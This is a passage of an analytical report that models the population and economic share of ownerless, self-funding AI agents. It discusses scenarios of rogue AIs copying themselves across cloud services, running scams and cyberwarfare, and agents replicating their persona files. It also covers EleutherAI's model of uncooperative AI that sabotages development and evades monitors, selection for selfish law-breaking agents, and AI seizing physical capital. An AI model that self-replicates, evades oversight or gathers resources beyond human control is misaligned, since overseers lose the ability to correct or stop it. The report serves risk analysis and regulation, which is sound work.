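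Estimates of demand for ownerless agents' work are mostly guesswork. 01.me counts about a billion knowledge workers in the world, who work roughly 2 trillion hours a year. The low, middle and high cases assume that customers would give one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of those hours, respectively, to a seller that nobody can sue. All three assume that an agent works as fast as a person. Agents run continuously in the low and middle cases and for 40 hours a week in the high case.

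| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue open to them, per year | $1.4 million | $100 million | $4.5 billion |
| Cost per agent, per year | $8,736 | $8,736 | $2,080 |
| Revenue ceiling | 160 | 11,400 | 2.2 million |
| Compute they can rent, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| Average compute per agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Compute ceiling | 50,000 | 250,000 | 4.2 million |
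| Work they can sell, in hours per year | 2 million | 200 million | 2 billion |
| Hours per agent, per year | 8,736 | 8,736 | 2,080 |
| Demand ceiling | 230 | 23,000 | 960,000 |
| Lowest ceiling | 160 | 11,400 | 960,000 |

Despite the shortage of chips, compute is not the tightest limit on the number of agents in any of the cases. In the middle case, 11,400 agents would need only 5,700 H100-equivalents, so they would run out of paying customers long before they ran out of compute. This conclusion depends on guesses about revenue, but in the middle case those guesses would have to be more than twenty times too low for compute to become the limit.

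The number in December 2026 will probably be much closer to the low case than to the middle one. The earlier guess of $14,000 a year for ownerless agents' x402 payments would keep fewer than two of them running continuously on a cheap model. Agents that earn and spend outside x402 could raise the total into the hundreds. A total in the tens of thousands seems unlikely unless most of the agents pay their costs from savings or crime.

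Faster agents would lower the demand ceiling. 01.me estimates that an agent can produce 10 to 100 times as much code or written work as a person who doesn't use AI. At 10 times, 96,000 agents could do the work of the 960,000 in the high case. The number of agents could therefore fall without reducing their total output, which is another reason to be careful with headcounts.

Cheaper inference raises the revenue ceiling. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If the cost per agent fell 13-fold and revenue stayed at $100 million, the revenue ceiling in the middle case would rise from 11,400 agents to about 149,000. The rise would probably be smaller, because competition would push down prices and therefore revenue. There would also still be only enough work for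 23,000 agents, so the population could at most roughly double. A larger increase would require customers to trust ownerless agents with more kinds of work.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed published forecast is far higher than these estimates for late 2026. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is a scenario that branches off in mid-2026 from AI 2027, an earlier scenario about very rapid AI progress. It follows "rogue AIs", which copy themselves from one cloud service to another without human oversight. In it, a company first develops an AI capable of this in early 2026. About six months later, someone openly releases a similarly capable model, and people start deploying it, often with some cryptocurrency and an instruction to earn more.

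The scenario has about 100,000 rogue instances in November 2026, divided by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous goals | 7% | 7,000 |
| Destructive goals | 3% | 3,000 |

In the scenario, there are about 1 million rogue AIs by April 2027. Part of the increase follows the theft of Agent-2, a much stronger model that criminals sell on the dark web and that soon replaces most of the earlier rogues. The scenario's "Rogue AI Count Forecast" estimates a saturation level, at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult, and the population is still below it in November 2026. In a comment on the scenario, Ånestrand says the total could not exceed a few million because models as capable as Agent-2 are too large. This limit comes from the supply of compute. Three million instances using half an H100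 each would need 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well over half of the estimated neocloud supply, and a large model would need more per instance.

Many of these rogue agents are not ownerless. Most of those that earn money pay into anonymous accounts belonging to the people or companies that deployed them, and the rest keep everything to fund more copies. Ånestrand calls both kinds rogue because nobody can control them, but also says that many still follow human instructions. A person who gives an agent its instructions and collects its income is its principal in practice. The cyberwarfare agents start with state resources and mostly serve states. If more than half of the 70,000 earners pay someone, fewer than 35,000 are fully independent. Adding all the agents in the last two rows gives an upper limit of about 45,000 without a beneficiary, less than half of the headline figure. Some of the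 agents that pay a deployer may be ownerless if the deployer can't direct them, but much of their money would still end up with a human.

Growth from 100,000 to 1 million agents in five months is 58% a month, or a doubling every six to seven weeks. If each copy needs a $500 budget and 5% of agents are removed each month, each agent would need an average surplus of about $73 a week. That is more than twice what the blogging agent made in a good week, but a capable freelance agent might manage it. Finding enough customers would be harder. At $168 a week each, 100,000 agents would need an income of $874 million a year, about 22 times the value of all x402 payments, and 1 million would need $8.7 billion. In the scenario, states and deployers provide some of this money, and crime provides more.

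Nothing observed by December 2026 comes close to 100,000 ownerless agents. The payments behind the low ceiling would support only about 160. Payment data could miss a large criminal population, but in the scenario, governments have been trying to track down and shut off the rogue agents since the summer, the public has briefly panicked, and the agents' crimes are harming people. There is no public record of a campaign against a population anywhere near that size.

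The scenario seems to have predicted agents' earnings too early. People did release open-source agents designed to copy and fund themselves roughly on schedule, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed five out of six freelance projects in July 2026, and open-weight models were further behind. Ånestrand also wrote the scenario to start a debate and did not present it as the most likely future. The same growth could still start a year or two later, so the missed date is much stronger evidence about 2026 than about 2028.

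### Agents that rent their models

Ånestrand's rogues need enough hardware to run a whole model. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents that instead buy access to someone else's model. An OpenClaw agent is distinguished from others by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that specify the character and goals the model should adopt. The software that runs the agent is free to download, so to copy itself, the agent only has to put these text files on another server and start the software there. A model's files are at least a million times larger, and AI companies guard the ones they don't release.

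The essay concludes that such agents will appear sooner than models that copy their own weights, since even a fairly weak agent can manage the technical steps. Getting money is harder. The essay mentions experiments in which agents try to fund themselves through gig work, prediction markets and token launches, and says many fail. It compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilisation.

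In the population model, small files make an agent cheaper to copy but not to run. An agent could store a million copies of its 50 kilobytes on a 50-gigabyte drive, but each would still need about $1 an hour of inference to do any work, so it makes sense to count only running agents. Rented access also raises the compute limit, because these agents can buy inference from the whole market instead of finding their own chips. That makes little difference if revenue is already the tighter limit.

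Dependence on model suppliers could greatly raise the removal rate. When the essay appeared in early 2026, only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long periods, and a handful of companies sold access to them. If those companies acted together, they could remove a large part of the population at once. A population of 10,000 agents with a copying rate of 10% a month and a removal rate of 5% grows by 5% a month. If suppliers cut off 80% of those agents in one month, the remaining 2,000 would need almost three years to recover. Good open-weight models make a coordinated cutoff harder, because many more companies can sell access to them.

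For these small agents to become numerous, they would have to earn the full price of their inference, and suppliers would have to tolerate them or fail to notice them. Suppliers are more likely to do so if the agents cause no obvious harm. According to the essay, such an agent looks much like any other web application that calls a language model. A few thousand harmless agents might therefore last for years, attracting much less attention than the same number running scams would.

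### The total number of agents

To turn any of these numbers into a share, we need the total number of agents in the world, nearly all of which have owners. Nobody has counted them, so forecasters estimate how many agents the available computing power could run. Their estimates depend heavily on what they count as one agent.

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They worked out how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day and divided by the number that represents a day of human work:

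1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for 10–100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures for ChatGPT suggested about 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.
2. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by this gives 80 million workers.
3. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. A day of such work takes 0.8–8 million tokens, which gives 2.4–24 million workers.
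4. Combining the answers from steps 2 and 3 gives a median of 7 million.

These workers can only do tasks the model can already do, so 7 million of them could not replace 7 million employees. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, an approach used in some earlier work, gives only about 100,000.

01.me got a similar number, 6.8 million, for the whole world in early 2026. It calculated how many full-time agents AI companies' revenue could pay for (about 8 million), the world's chips could run (6.8 million) and the electricity supply could support (15.4 million), and took the lowest. The similarity to the estimate for OpenAI alone is a coincidence. 01.me assumed a stock of only 6 million H200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100 in processing power, whereas Epoch AI estimated that at least 12 million H100-equivalents were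 operating. It also reserved hardware for each agent around the clock, even though each agent works only 40 hours a week. If agents took turns, the same chips could run about four times as many.

Combining the two sources gives a better figure for late 2026. 01.me assumes that 60% of chips are used for inference and that eight chips can run 15 agents. Applied to Epoch AI's 24–48 million H100-equivalents, this gives enough capacity for 27–54 million agents running continuously. The number running at any moment is lower. The table compares this capacity with the ceilings for ownerless agents, counting each part-time agent in the high case as 40/168 of a continuous one.

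| Population | Continuous agents | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling | 160 | 0.0003–0.0006% |
| Middle ceiling | 11,400 | 0.02–0.04% |
| High ceiling | 229,000 | 0.4–0.8% |
| Rogue Replication Timeline, November 2026 | 100,000 | 0.2–0.4% |

Even the high ceiling is less than 1% of capacity. If ownerless agents use weaker models than owned ones, their share of capability would be smaller still.

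01.me projects that the total will grow to 62 million full-time agents in 2028, 1.4 billion in 2030 and 72 billion in 2035. It projects that companies will use efficiency gains to run better models until about 2028, then move routine work to small, cheap models so that the same chips can run many more agents. The later figures look unreliable. Between 2026 and 2035, 01.me projects 60-fold growth in the number of chips and 52-fold growth in model efficiency, which would raise the number of agents from 6.8 million to 21 billion. The projected 72 billion is more than three times that, and the difference may come from keeping the chips busier. Demand would also have to reach nine full-time agents for every person on Earth.

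Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 a single company, the leading AI developer, will use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. That is equivalent to 50 million workers thinking at human speed. The forecast assumes that AI research is largely automated by then and that the company has specialised inference chips.

If 01.me's forecast through 2030 is right, the total number of agents will double about every six months, growing about 200-fold between 2026 and 2030. An ownerless population that doubled every 13 months would grow about 12-fold over the same period, so its share of all agents would fall by about 94%.

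## Models of two AI populations competing for share

Because owned AI is growing too, forecasting the ownerless share means comparing two growth rates. It helps to divide all agents into an owned pool and an ownerless pool and follow the ratio between them. If *x* is the number of ownerless agents per owned agent, then

*x*(next year) = *R* × *x* + *L*

*R* is relative growth, the ownerless pool's yearly growth factor divided by the owned pool's. The ownerless pool's factor is calculated after subtracting agents that shut down, go bankrupt or gain an owner. *L* is leakage, the fraction of the owned pool made up of agents that lose their owners during the year and can support themselves. The ownerless share is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), which is close to *x* when *x* is small.

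Suppose that 100,000 of the world's 10 million agents are ownerless. The owned pool doubles every six months, so it quadruples every year. The ownerless pool only doubles every year, so *R* is 0.5. One owned agent in 10,000 leaks each year.

| Year | Owned agents | Ownerless agents | Ownerless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 million | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 | 40 million | 204,000 | 0.51% |
| 2 | 158 million | 424,000 | 0.27% |
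| 3 | 634 million | 911,000 | 0.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 billion | 2.1 million | 0.08% |

After four years there are 21 times as many ownerless agents, but their share has fallen by 92%. The share eventually settles at about *L* ÷ (1 − *R*), or 0.02%, whatever its starting value. If *R* were above 1, the share would keep rising until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of customers.

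### EleutherAI's model of uncooperative AI

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the most developed model of this kind in 2026. It divides the AI labour used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a later, better audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to make successor systems misbehave. The model classifies work by task, so a single AI system can do both kinds.

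The model classifies AIs by how they behave during AI development, not by whether they have owners. A company's own agent that sabotages a training run is uncooperative, while an ownerless agent that did honest development work would be cooperative. The model's results are therefore not forecasts of the ownerless share, but its structure is useful because both problems involve two AI populations competing for share.

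New uncooperative labour comes from two sources, and developers stop some of it:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − *f*) × (*k* × (cooperative AI labour + human labour) + *u* × uncooperative AI labour)

- *k* is leakage, the fraction of well-meant work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. The central estimate is 0.062.
- *u* is relative reproduction, which compares how well uncooperative and cooperative labour reproduce themselves. The central value is 1, so neither has an advantage.
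- *f* is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both noticed and fixed. It starts at 0.28.

As new AI systems replace old ones, the uncooperative share moves towards the uncooperative fraction of new systems. The fraction of problems that get fixed, *f*, changes over time, because cooperative labour improves monitoring while uncooperative labour finds ways to evade it. But to keep suppression simple, EleutherAI assumes that developers fix known problems at a single constant rate and that the same *f* applies to new leakage and to established misbehaviour.

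The starting share of 5% is double the roughly 2.5% of AI behaviour that was uncooperative in tests and monitoring, based on a guess that monitors notice half of such behaviour. EleutherAI then chose the leakage rate that would keep the share near 5% today. Human labour starts at five times AI labour. If AI labour is counted as 1, leakage produces 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) = 0.37 units of uncooperative labour, and the existing uncooperative pool reproduces another 0.05. Fixes remove 28% of the total, leaving 0.30 out of about 5.9 units of total production, which is again 5%.

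This balance changes as AI takes over the work. At first, uncooperative AI does less than 1% of all development labour, so its reproduction hardly matters and most new misbehaviour comes from human mistakes. Once AI does nearly all the work, uncooperative AI reproduces itself on a much larger scale. It also gets better at evading monitors, which lowers the fraction fixed to about 19%.

With the central parameter values, the uncooperative share settles near 25%. It crosses 10%, EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk, about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour. It takes more than five years from that point to pass 20%. The long-run share depends heavily on some parameters and not at all on others.

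| Single change to the central values | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| No change | About 25% |
| A different starting share | About 25% |
| Leakage at half the estimate | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| About three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems about six times as fast | Just under 10% |

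EleutherAI also varied seven uncertain parameters together, and uncooperative AI's share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the fastest quarter passed that level within five months of AI labour matching human labour. When leakage and reproduction also fluctuated over time, only 20–29% of runs stayed below 10%. Temporary disadvantages for uncooperative AI do too little lasting good to offset the lasting damage that temporary advantages can do.

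The 25% figure is far from certain. EleutherAI has no direct measurement of relative reproduction and only indirect evidence on leakage. It also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour spreads to successor systems, when most of it does not. If only a tenth spread, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The more reliable result is that the share can rise several-fold with no change in anyone's behaviour, because AI does more of the work.

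### Adapting the model to ownerless agents

Several parts of EleutherAI's model have close counterparts for ownerless agents, but most of the numbers need replacing.

| In EleutherAI's model | For ownerless agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Deliberate release, abandonment, an owner's death, escape | The process does, but the 0.062 does not |
| Relative reproduction | Growth from an agent's own surplus, compared with the growth of owned AI | Yes, but 1 is probably too high for now |
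| Suppression | Bankruptcy, shutdown, recovery by an owner | Partly, because bankruptcy needs no detection |
| Fixes that destroy or redirect labour | Shutdown destroys an agent, while recovery returns it to the owned pool | Yes |
| Evasion of monitors | Hiding from hosting companies and police | Only for agents that somebody wants to stop |

Leakage is probably much lower for ownership than for misbehaviour. An AI system can misbehave by accident during any task, but an agent has to lose its owner and then earn its own running costs before it joins the ownerless pool. In an earlier example, 1,000 agents a month lost their owners and 5% of them could support themselves. That is 600 a year, or roughly 0.001–0.002% of the 27–54 million agents the world's chips could run. The worked run's *L* of 0.01% is several times higher.

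Suppression also works differently, because developers can only fix misbehaviour they have noticed, while an agent that can't pay for its computing stops whether or not anyone notices.

In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative labour grows because it weakens oversight, which lets more of it through. That feedback is also mostly missing for ownerless agents. Having more of them would not make bankruptcy rarer, and competition for customers would probably make it more common. The exception would be a criminal population large enough to overwhelm the people trying to shut it down.

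### When each side can copy the other

EleutherAI sets relative reproduction at 1 partly because of the strategy-stealing assumption. As Christiano states it, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from a game theory proof in which one player adopts whatever winning strategy the other is assumed to have.

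In the two-pool equation, perfect copying means that *R* is 1. The ownerless share would then stay constant without leakage, and leakage of 0.01% a year would raise it by only about one percentage point in a century.

Christiano wrote about the assumption partly to find ways it could fail. An obvious one is that people may not learn to align AI, in which case they could not get equally capable systems to copy an unaligned AI's strategies for them. People are also physically fragile, so an AI could threaten them in ways they could not threaten it. Some people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might, so they would compete less for influence over it. Christiano expects this to give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards.

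Christiano later added that people may hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. For ownerless agents, this kind of leakage occurs when a developer releases an agent with its own wallet and some starting money, which moves capital into the ownerless pool. Others can't prevent that transfer by copying the agent's strategy, however skilfully they do it.

The researcher Wei Dai objected to assuming by default that copying will succeed. Dai argued that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also go along with the user's mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the relevant wish is broad, such as making money while keeping the user in control of the company and its profits.

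Wei Dai's objection is weaker when owned agents compete with ownerless ones. An owner doesn't need to understand a trading strategy to let an agent use it, and both kinds of agent can run the same open-weight models. An owner who insists on approving every step would still slow the agent somewhat.

But some advantages are hard or impossible to copy, such as a company's investors and access to restricted models, or an ownerless agent's freedom from lawsuits. These differences probably keep *R* below 1 in lawful work, but it could be above 1 in crime.

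### Selection for selfish agents

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a reason to expect AIs that serve themselves to outcompete other AIs. Natural selection acts on any population that meets three conditions: its members vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three because people customise them for different purposes, developers build new systems from old ones, and the most successful designs get copied.

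Hendrycks then argues that selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the lawful options of one that never breaks it, plus some profitable illegal ones. It should therefore do better on average, and people or other AIs will copy it more often. Since AI generations could last minutes instead of decades, such traits might spread quickly.

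This would not necessarily raise the ownerless share. Many of Hendrycks's examples involve owned agents, whose companies loosen the rules to keep up with competitors. If owned and ownerless agents both became more ruthless, AI would become more dangerous but *R* would stay the same. For *R* to rise, selection would have to improve ownerless agents faster than profit-seeking owners improve theirs.

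*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a farming game to study how serving people affects an agent's growth. AI agents grow barley or hops, trade with each other to make beer, and divide the beer between humans and the expansion of their own farms. An agent that gives humans half its beer expands half as fast as an equally productive agent that gives them none. In simulations where language models made the decisions, selfish agents soon outcompeted those whose only principle was to share.

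Refusing to trade with selfish agents slowed this process. The strictest agents refused to deal with anyone who didn't apply the same rule. They kept selfishness out for longer, but collapsed quickly once enough selfish agents appeared, because they had too few partners left. The most durable agents shared and enforced the rule only when they were a large enough majority.

Chassang's game would suggest an *R* of 2 if owners spent half of what their agents earned. But the game leaves out human control, and owners can reinvest the profits and add money from outside. The game's result about trade is more relevant, because businesses could hold *R* down by refusing to deal with ownerless agents if they could recognise them. A real customer may see only a wallet address, so this may be harder than in the game, where agents can see what principles a partner follows before they trade.

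*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the main reply to Hendrycks. They compare present AI to domesticated animals. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by choosing which ones reproduce, and people similarly choose which AI systems to release, copy and retire. Competition between companies can even favour safety. Airlines, for example, have become safer partly because passengers avoid dangerous ones. Domesticated AI could still be harmful, since an army might breed it for lethality, but it would have the traits its breeders wanted.

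However, Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing. That is a fair description of ownerless agents that replicate, so their main reply doesn't cover the case that matters most here. Another of their arguments does. Intelligent agents might plan their own changes instead of undergoing blind selection, and would then have no particular reason to become selfish. This seems plausible for very capable agents, but less convincing for a cheap agent that copies its files with small changes and survives only if it can pay its bills.

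*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Much of their dispute with Boudry is about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Boudry thinks they exaggerate, because people have controlled the reproduction of every AI system so far. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that a threat this serious calls for precaution even without scientific certainty.

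Both sides want to prevent uncontrolled evolution. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and suggests that domesticated AIs will have to hunt down feral ones. The ban would reduce *L*, and the hunting would reduce *R*. Boudry also notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. That makes total takeover seem less likely, but a parasite can take a substantial share of its host's resources without killing it.

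### Shared failures

An ownerless pool can outgrow the owned pool in most years and still lose share in the long run. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and can therefore fail together. Selection in such a population favours the highest compound growth across good and bad years.

Helping people can be worthwhile for AI. It uses resources that could have gone into copying, but after a shared failure, people may choose to restore the systems that had helped them. The benefit disappears if people restore systems regardless of how they behaved, or if AI becomes good enough at restoring itself.

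An ownerless agent has no owner to restart it after a shared failure. Suppose the ownerless pool grows 20% relative to the owned pool in each of nine years. In the tenth year, model suppliers cut off service, which shrinks the ownerless pool by 90% relative to the owned one. Over the decade, *x* is multiplied by 1.2⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.52. A steady *R* of 0.94 would give the same result, so the ownerless share would shrink over the decade.

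### Measuring relative growth

Relative growth changes the forecast more than any other parameter. When *R* is below 1, doubling the leakage roughly doubles the long-run share, but that share can still be tiny. A small change in *R* near 1 can determine whether ownerless agents remain marginal or eventually dominate. The table assumes leakage of 0.01% a year and a starting share of 0.02%.

| *R* | Ownerless share |
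|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays at 0.02% |
| 0.9 | Levels off at 0.1% |
| 0.99 | Approaches 1% over about two centuries |
| 1.1 | Passes 50% after about 71 years |
| 2 | Passes 50% after about 12 years |

Nobody has measured *R*, and it depends on which total the share refers to. The estimates here use the previous section's example of agents that fail one week in ten, an invented rate, and double in number every 13 months, which is growth by a factor of 1.9 a year. If the number of owned agents quadruples each year, *R* is about 0.5 for the number of agents. If owned AI's compute grows by a factor of two to three a year and each ownerless agent keeps using the same amount, *R* is 0.6 to 0.95 for compute.

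The most direct way to measure *R* would be to follow a group of ownerless agents for a year, preferably ones whose sealed hardware helps prove that no person controls them. Researchers could record how much computing the agents and all their copies bought, then compare its growth with that of owned AI. They would have to include agents that stopped running or gained an owner, because studying only the survivors would greatly overestimate *R*. A second comparison, with owned agents that run the same models and do the same work, would show how much of the difference comes from ownership.

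There may be too few ownerless agents for such a study, and releasing more would create the population that Boudry wants to ban. Researchers could instead run contained tests, giving agents the same model and starting money but allowing only some of them to call on an owner for help. EleutherAI, which wants research on the reproduction of uncooperative AI to be a high priority, points out that a simulation can encourage agents to look for the best strategy, but that its surroundings are hard to make realistic. The same drawback applies to these tests. Tracing real incidents avoids that problem, but the results arrive late and are difficult to turn into a growth rate.

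Researchers would also need to repeat any such measurement, because *R* could rise within months if a better open-weight model appeared or an agent found a new source of income, and it could fall just as quickly if suppliers closed that source. They should report the growth of each lineage separately, since an average can hide the fast-growing ones.

Regulators would need to decide in advance what result should make them act. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that risk assessments test whether an AI deployment can evolve enough to justify controls on its replication. For the ownerless share, an obvious threshold is an *R* that stays above 1 after counting a lineage's failures. Regulators should probably act somewhat earlier, because a lineage with an *R* of 2 would already have doubled relative to owned AI by the time a year of data confirmed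 that rate.

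## How much capital ownerless AI could own in the long run

An agent can go on getting richer after it has run out of customers, because capital earns income of its own. The long-run share of capital therefore depends on how fast ownerless agents' wealth compounds compared with everyone else's. Let *x* now be ownerless agents' capital divided by all other capital. If theirs grows at a yearly rate *a*, everyone else's grows at *b*, and they lose a fraction *λ* of their capital each year to seizure, theft or bankruptcy, then

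*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) × e^(*γt*), where *γ* = *a* − *b* − *λ*

The ratio of two exponentially growing amounts changes exponentially, at the difference between their growth rates. That difference, *a* − *b*, is the growth gap, and *γ* is the gap after losses. The previous section's *R* equals e^*γ*, so an *R* of 1.1 means a net gap of about 9.5 percentage points a year.

The time to reach a given share is ln(*x*(end) ÷ *x*(start)) ÷ *γ*. Going from 0.001% of the world's capital to 50% means raising *x* from 1/100,000 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5. The increase takes about 115 years at a net gap of 10 points, 23 years at 50 points and 11.5 years at 100 points.

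| Net growth gap | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 346 | 466 | 576 | 686 |
| 10 points | 69 | 93 | 115 | 137 |
| 50 points | 14 | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| 100 points | 6.9 | 9.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

At a 10-point gap, ownerless AI's share of capital takes 69 years to reach 1% and only another 46 to reach 50%, so these agents would barely show up in wealth statistics for most of that period.

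A starting share of 0.001%, or about $5 billion, is generous because it is six times the paper value of all Virtuals and Olas tokens combined. Starting from $50 million would add 46 years at a 10-point gap and about 5 years at a 100-point gap. The gap today is also probably negative. Nobody has measured it for capital, but the earlier rough values of *R* for compute, 0.6 to 0.95, correspond to gaps of about −51 to −5 points.

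Early growth rates would be a bad guide to later ones. An agent with $500 can double its capital in a year by saving $500 of its earnings from work. To double $5 million the same way, it would have to save 10,000 times as much. Once an agent is rich, the growth of its capital depends mostly on its investment returns and how much of them it reinvests.

### Inflows of new agents

Leakage also adds to ownerless agents' capital. If *L* is now the capital that leaks each year, as a fraction of everyone else's, then *x* changes by *γx* + *L* a year, which gives

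*x*(*t*) = (*x*(0) + *L*/*γ*) × e^(*γt*) − *L*/*γ*

The table again starts from a share of 0.001%. An *L* of 0.001% is an inflow of about $5 billion in the first year, and this amount grows with world capital.

| Net growth gap | No inflow | *L* = 0.001% | *L* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 points | Falls towards zero | Levels off at 0.02% | Levels off at 0.2% |
| 0 | Stays at 0.001% | 50% after 100,000 years | 50% after 10,000 years |
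| 10 points | 50% after 115 years | 91 years | 69 years |
| 50 points | 50% after 23 years | 21 years | 17 years |
| 100 points | 50% after 11.5 years | 10.8 years | 9.1 years |

With a positive gap, inflows only bring the date forward. With a negative gap, the share levels off at about *L* divided by the size of the gap, as in the two-pool model. Ownerless agents would have to receive about $2.5 trillion every year to hold 10% of today's world capital at a gap of −5 points. Accidental leakage could hardly reach that level, so it would take something like a widespread custom of leaving estates to agents that keep running without a principal after their owners die.

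### Saving and the rate of return

An agent without beneficiaries has nobody to pay profits to, so it might reinvest everything it earns. If it does, and other owners earn the same return *r* but reinvest only a fraction *s* of it, the agent's capital grows faster than theirs by *r*(1 − *s*), before counting what people save from wages.

If capital returns 6% a year and owners spend half of that, ownerless agents that reinvest everything grow their capital 3 percentage points faster and would take about 384 years to go from 0.001% of all capital to 50%. If the return is 100% a year and owners still spend half, the gap is 50 points and the time falls to 23 years. Saving more would therefore give ownerless agents little advantage by itself in today's economy, but it could matter a great deal in one where reinvested capital doubles every year.

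Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain how such an economy could arise. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital has needed people to use it. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. Accumulating capital therefore lowered the return on it and raised wages, and capital's share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40%. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is a poor substitute for labour.

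Robots and AI that could replace workers in every kind of production would remove this limit. An extra robot would no longer need an extra worker, so returns would stay high as the number of robots grew, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%. Interest rates would probably be many times higher than 5%.

If customers accepted a machine-made alternative to whatever people produced, people might still work, and might even earn high wages. But if some important goods still needed human labour, demand for that labour would grow sharply as everything else became cheap, and workers' share of income could rise. Ownerless agents would then compete for a smaller part of the economy.

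### A dual human–AI economy

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put AI-owned capital into a formal model. Output *Y* comes from physical capital *K*, which includes computers and robots, and a cognitive input *S*, which comes from human work *H* and from AI:

*Y* = (*αK*^*θ* + (1 − *α*)*S*^*θ*)^(1/*θ*), with *θ* < 0

*S* = (*βH*^*ω* + (1 − *β*)*AI*^*ω*)^(1/*ω*)

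A negative *θ* means that production needs both machines and instructions. The value of *ω* describes how AI relates to human work. If *ω* is negative, AI is a tool of little use without people. If it is between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task alone, which is what Growiec and colleagues mean by transformative AI.

For example, if *α* = ½, *θ* = −1, and *K* and *S* both equal 1, output is 1 and capital earns half of it. If AI then raises *S* to 100 while the number of machines stays the same, output rises only to 1.98, because there aren't enough machines to carry out all the instructions. Capital now earns 99% of output. In the long run, the income shares of human work and AI software both tend to zero, and capital's share tends to one.

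Two further variables describe ownership. *ζ*(AI) is the fraction of income from AI services that goes to autonomous AI, and *ζ*(K) is the fraction of physical capital that autonomous AI owns. Growiec and colleagues use the same variables for foreign ownership, because a country's residents lose the income either way. Managers might let AI keep its proceeds, AI might take the proceeds by force, or the law might recognize it as a legal person. It might also work through human "puppets" or entirely outside the law.

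If AI keeps its proceeds but respects human property, humans and AI both accumulate capital in a dual economy. Growiec and colleagues argue that *ζ*(K) then tends to one as human work becomes negligible compared with AI's. AI would own almost all of the booming part of the economy, while the human part would be relatively stagnant.

That last step requires assumptions that the model doesn't contain. Human work can become negligible while human-owned machines still earn their full rent, and in this model rent on machines ends up as nearly all income. The AI-owned fraction depends on how fast each side's capital grows, but Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving and preferences unspecified. They describe the human part of the economy as combining human-owned capital with human work, perhaps helped by AI tools. If people used their machines only in this way, the shortage of human work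 would limit what the machines could earn. If people instead rented their machines to autonomous AI, or ran equally good AI of their own, they would earn the same return as an AI owner, and *ζ*(K) would tend to one only if they reinvested less of that return than AI owners did.

Income from AI services can't replace a growth gap in the long run, because it shrinks relative to everything else, but it can be large during the transition. Suppose AI services earn 10% of the world's $120 trillion output for 20 years, world output and capital grow at the same rate, and investment produces no growth gap. If ownerless agents collected and saved 1% of the income from AI services, they would gain $120 billion in the first year and end up with about 0.5% of world capital. Collecting and saving all of it would give them about 32%. Who receives this income during those years could therefore matter more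 than anything that happens after AI services become cheap.

Growiec and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which the two economies compete for land, energy or minerals and AI takes all physical capital. The growth-gap formula does not apply in that case, because AI's share of capital would jump instead of compounding.

### Whether people would keep what they own

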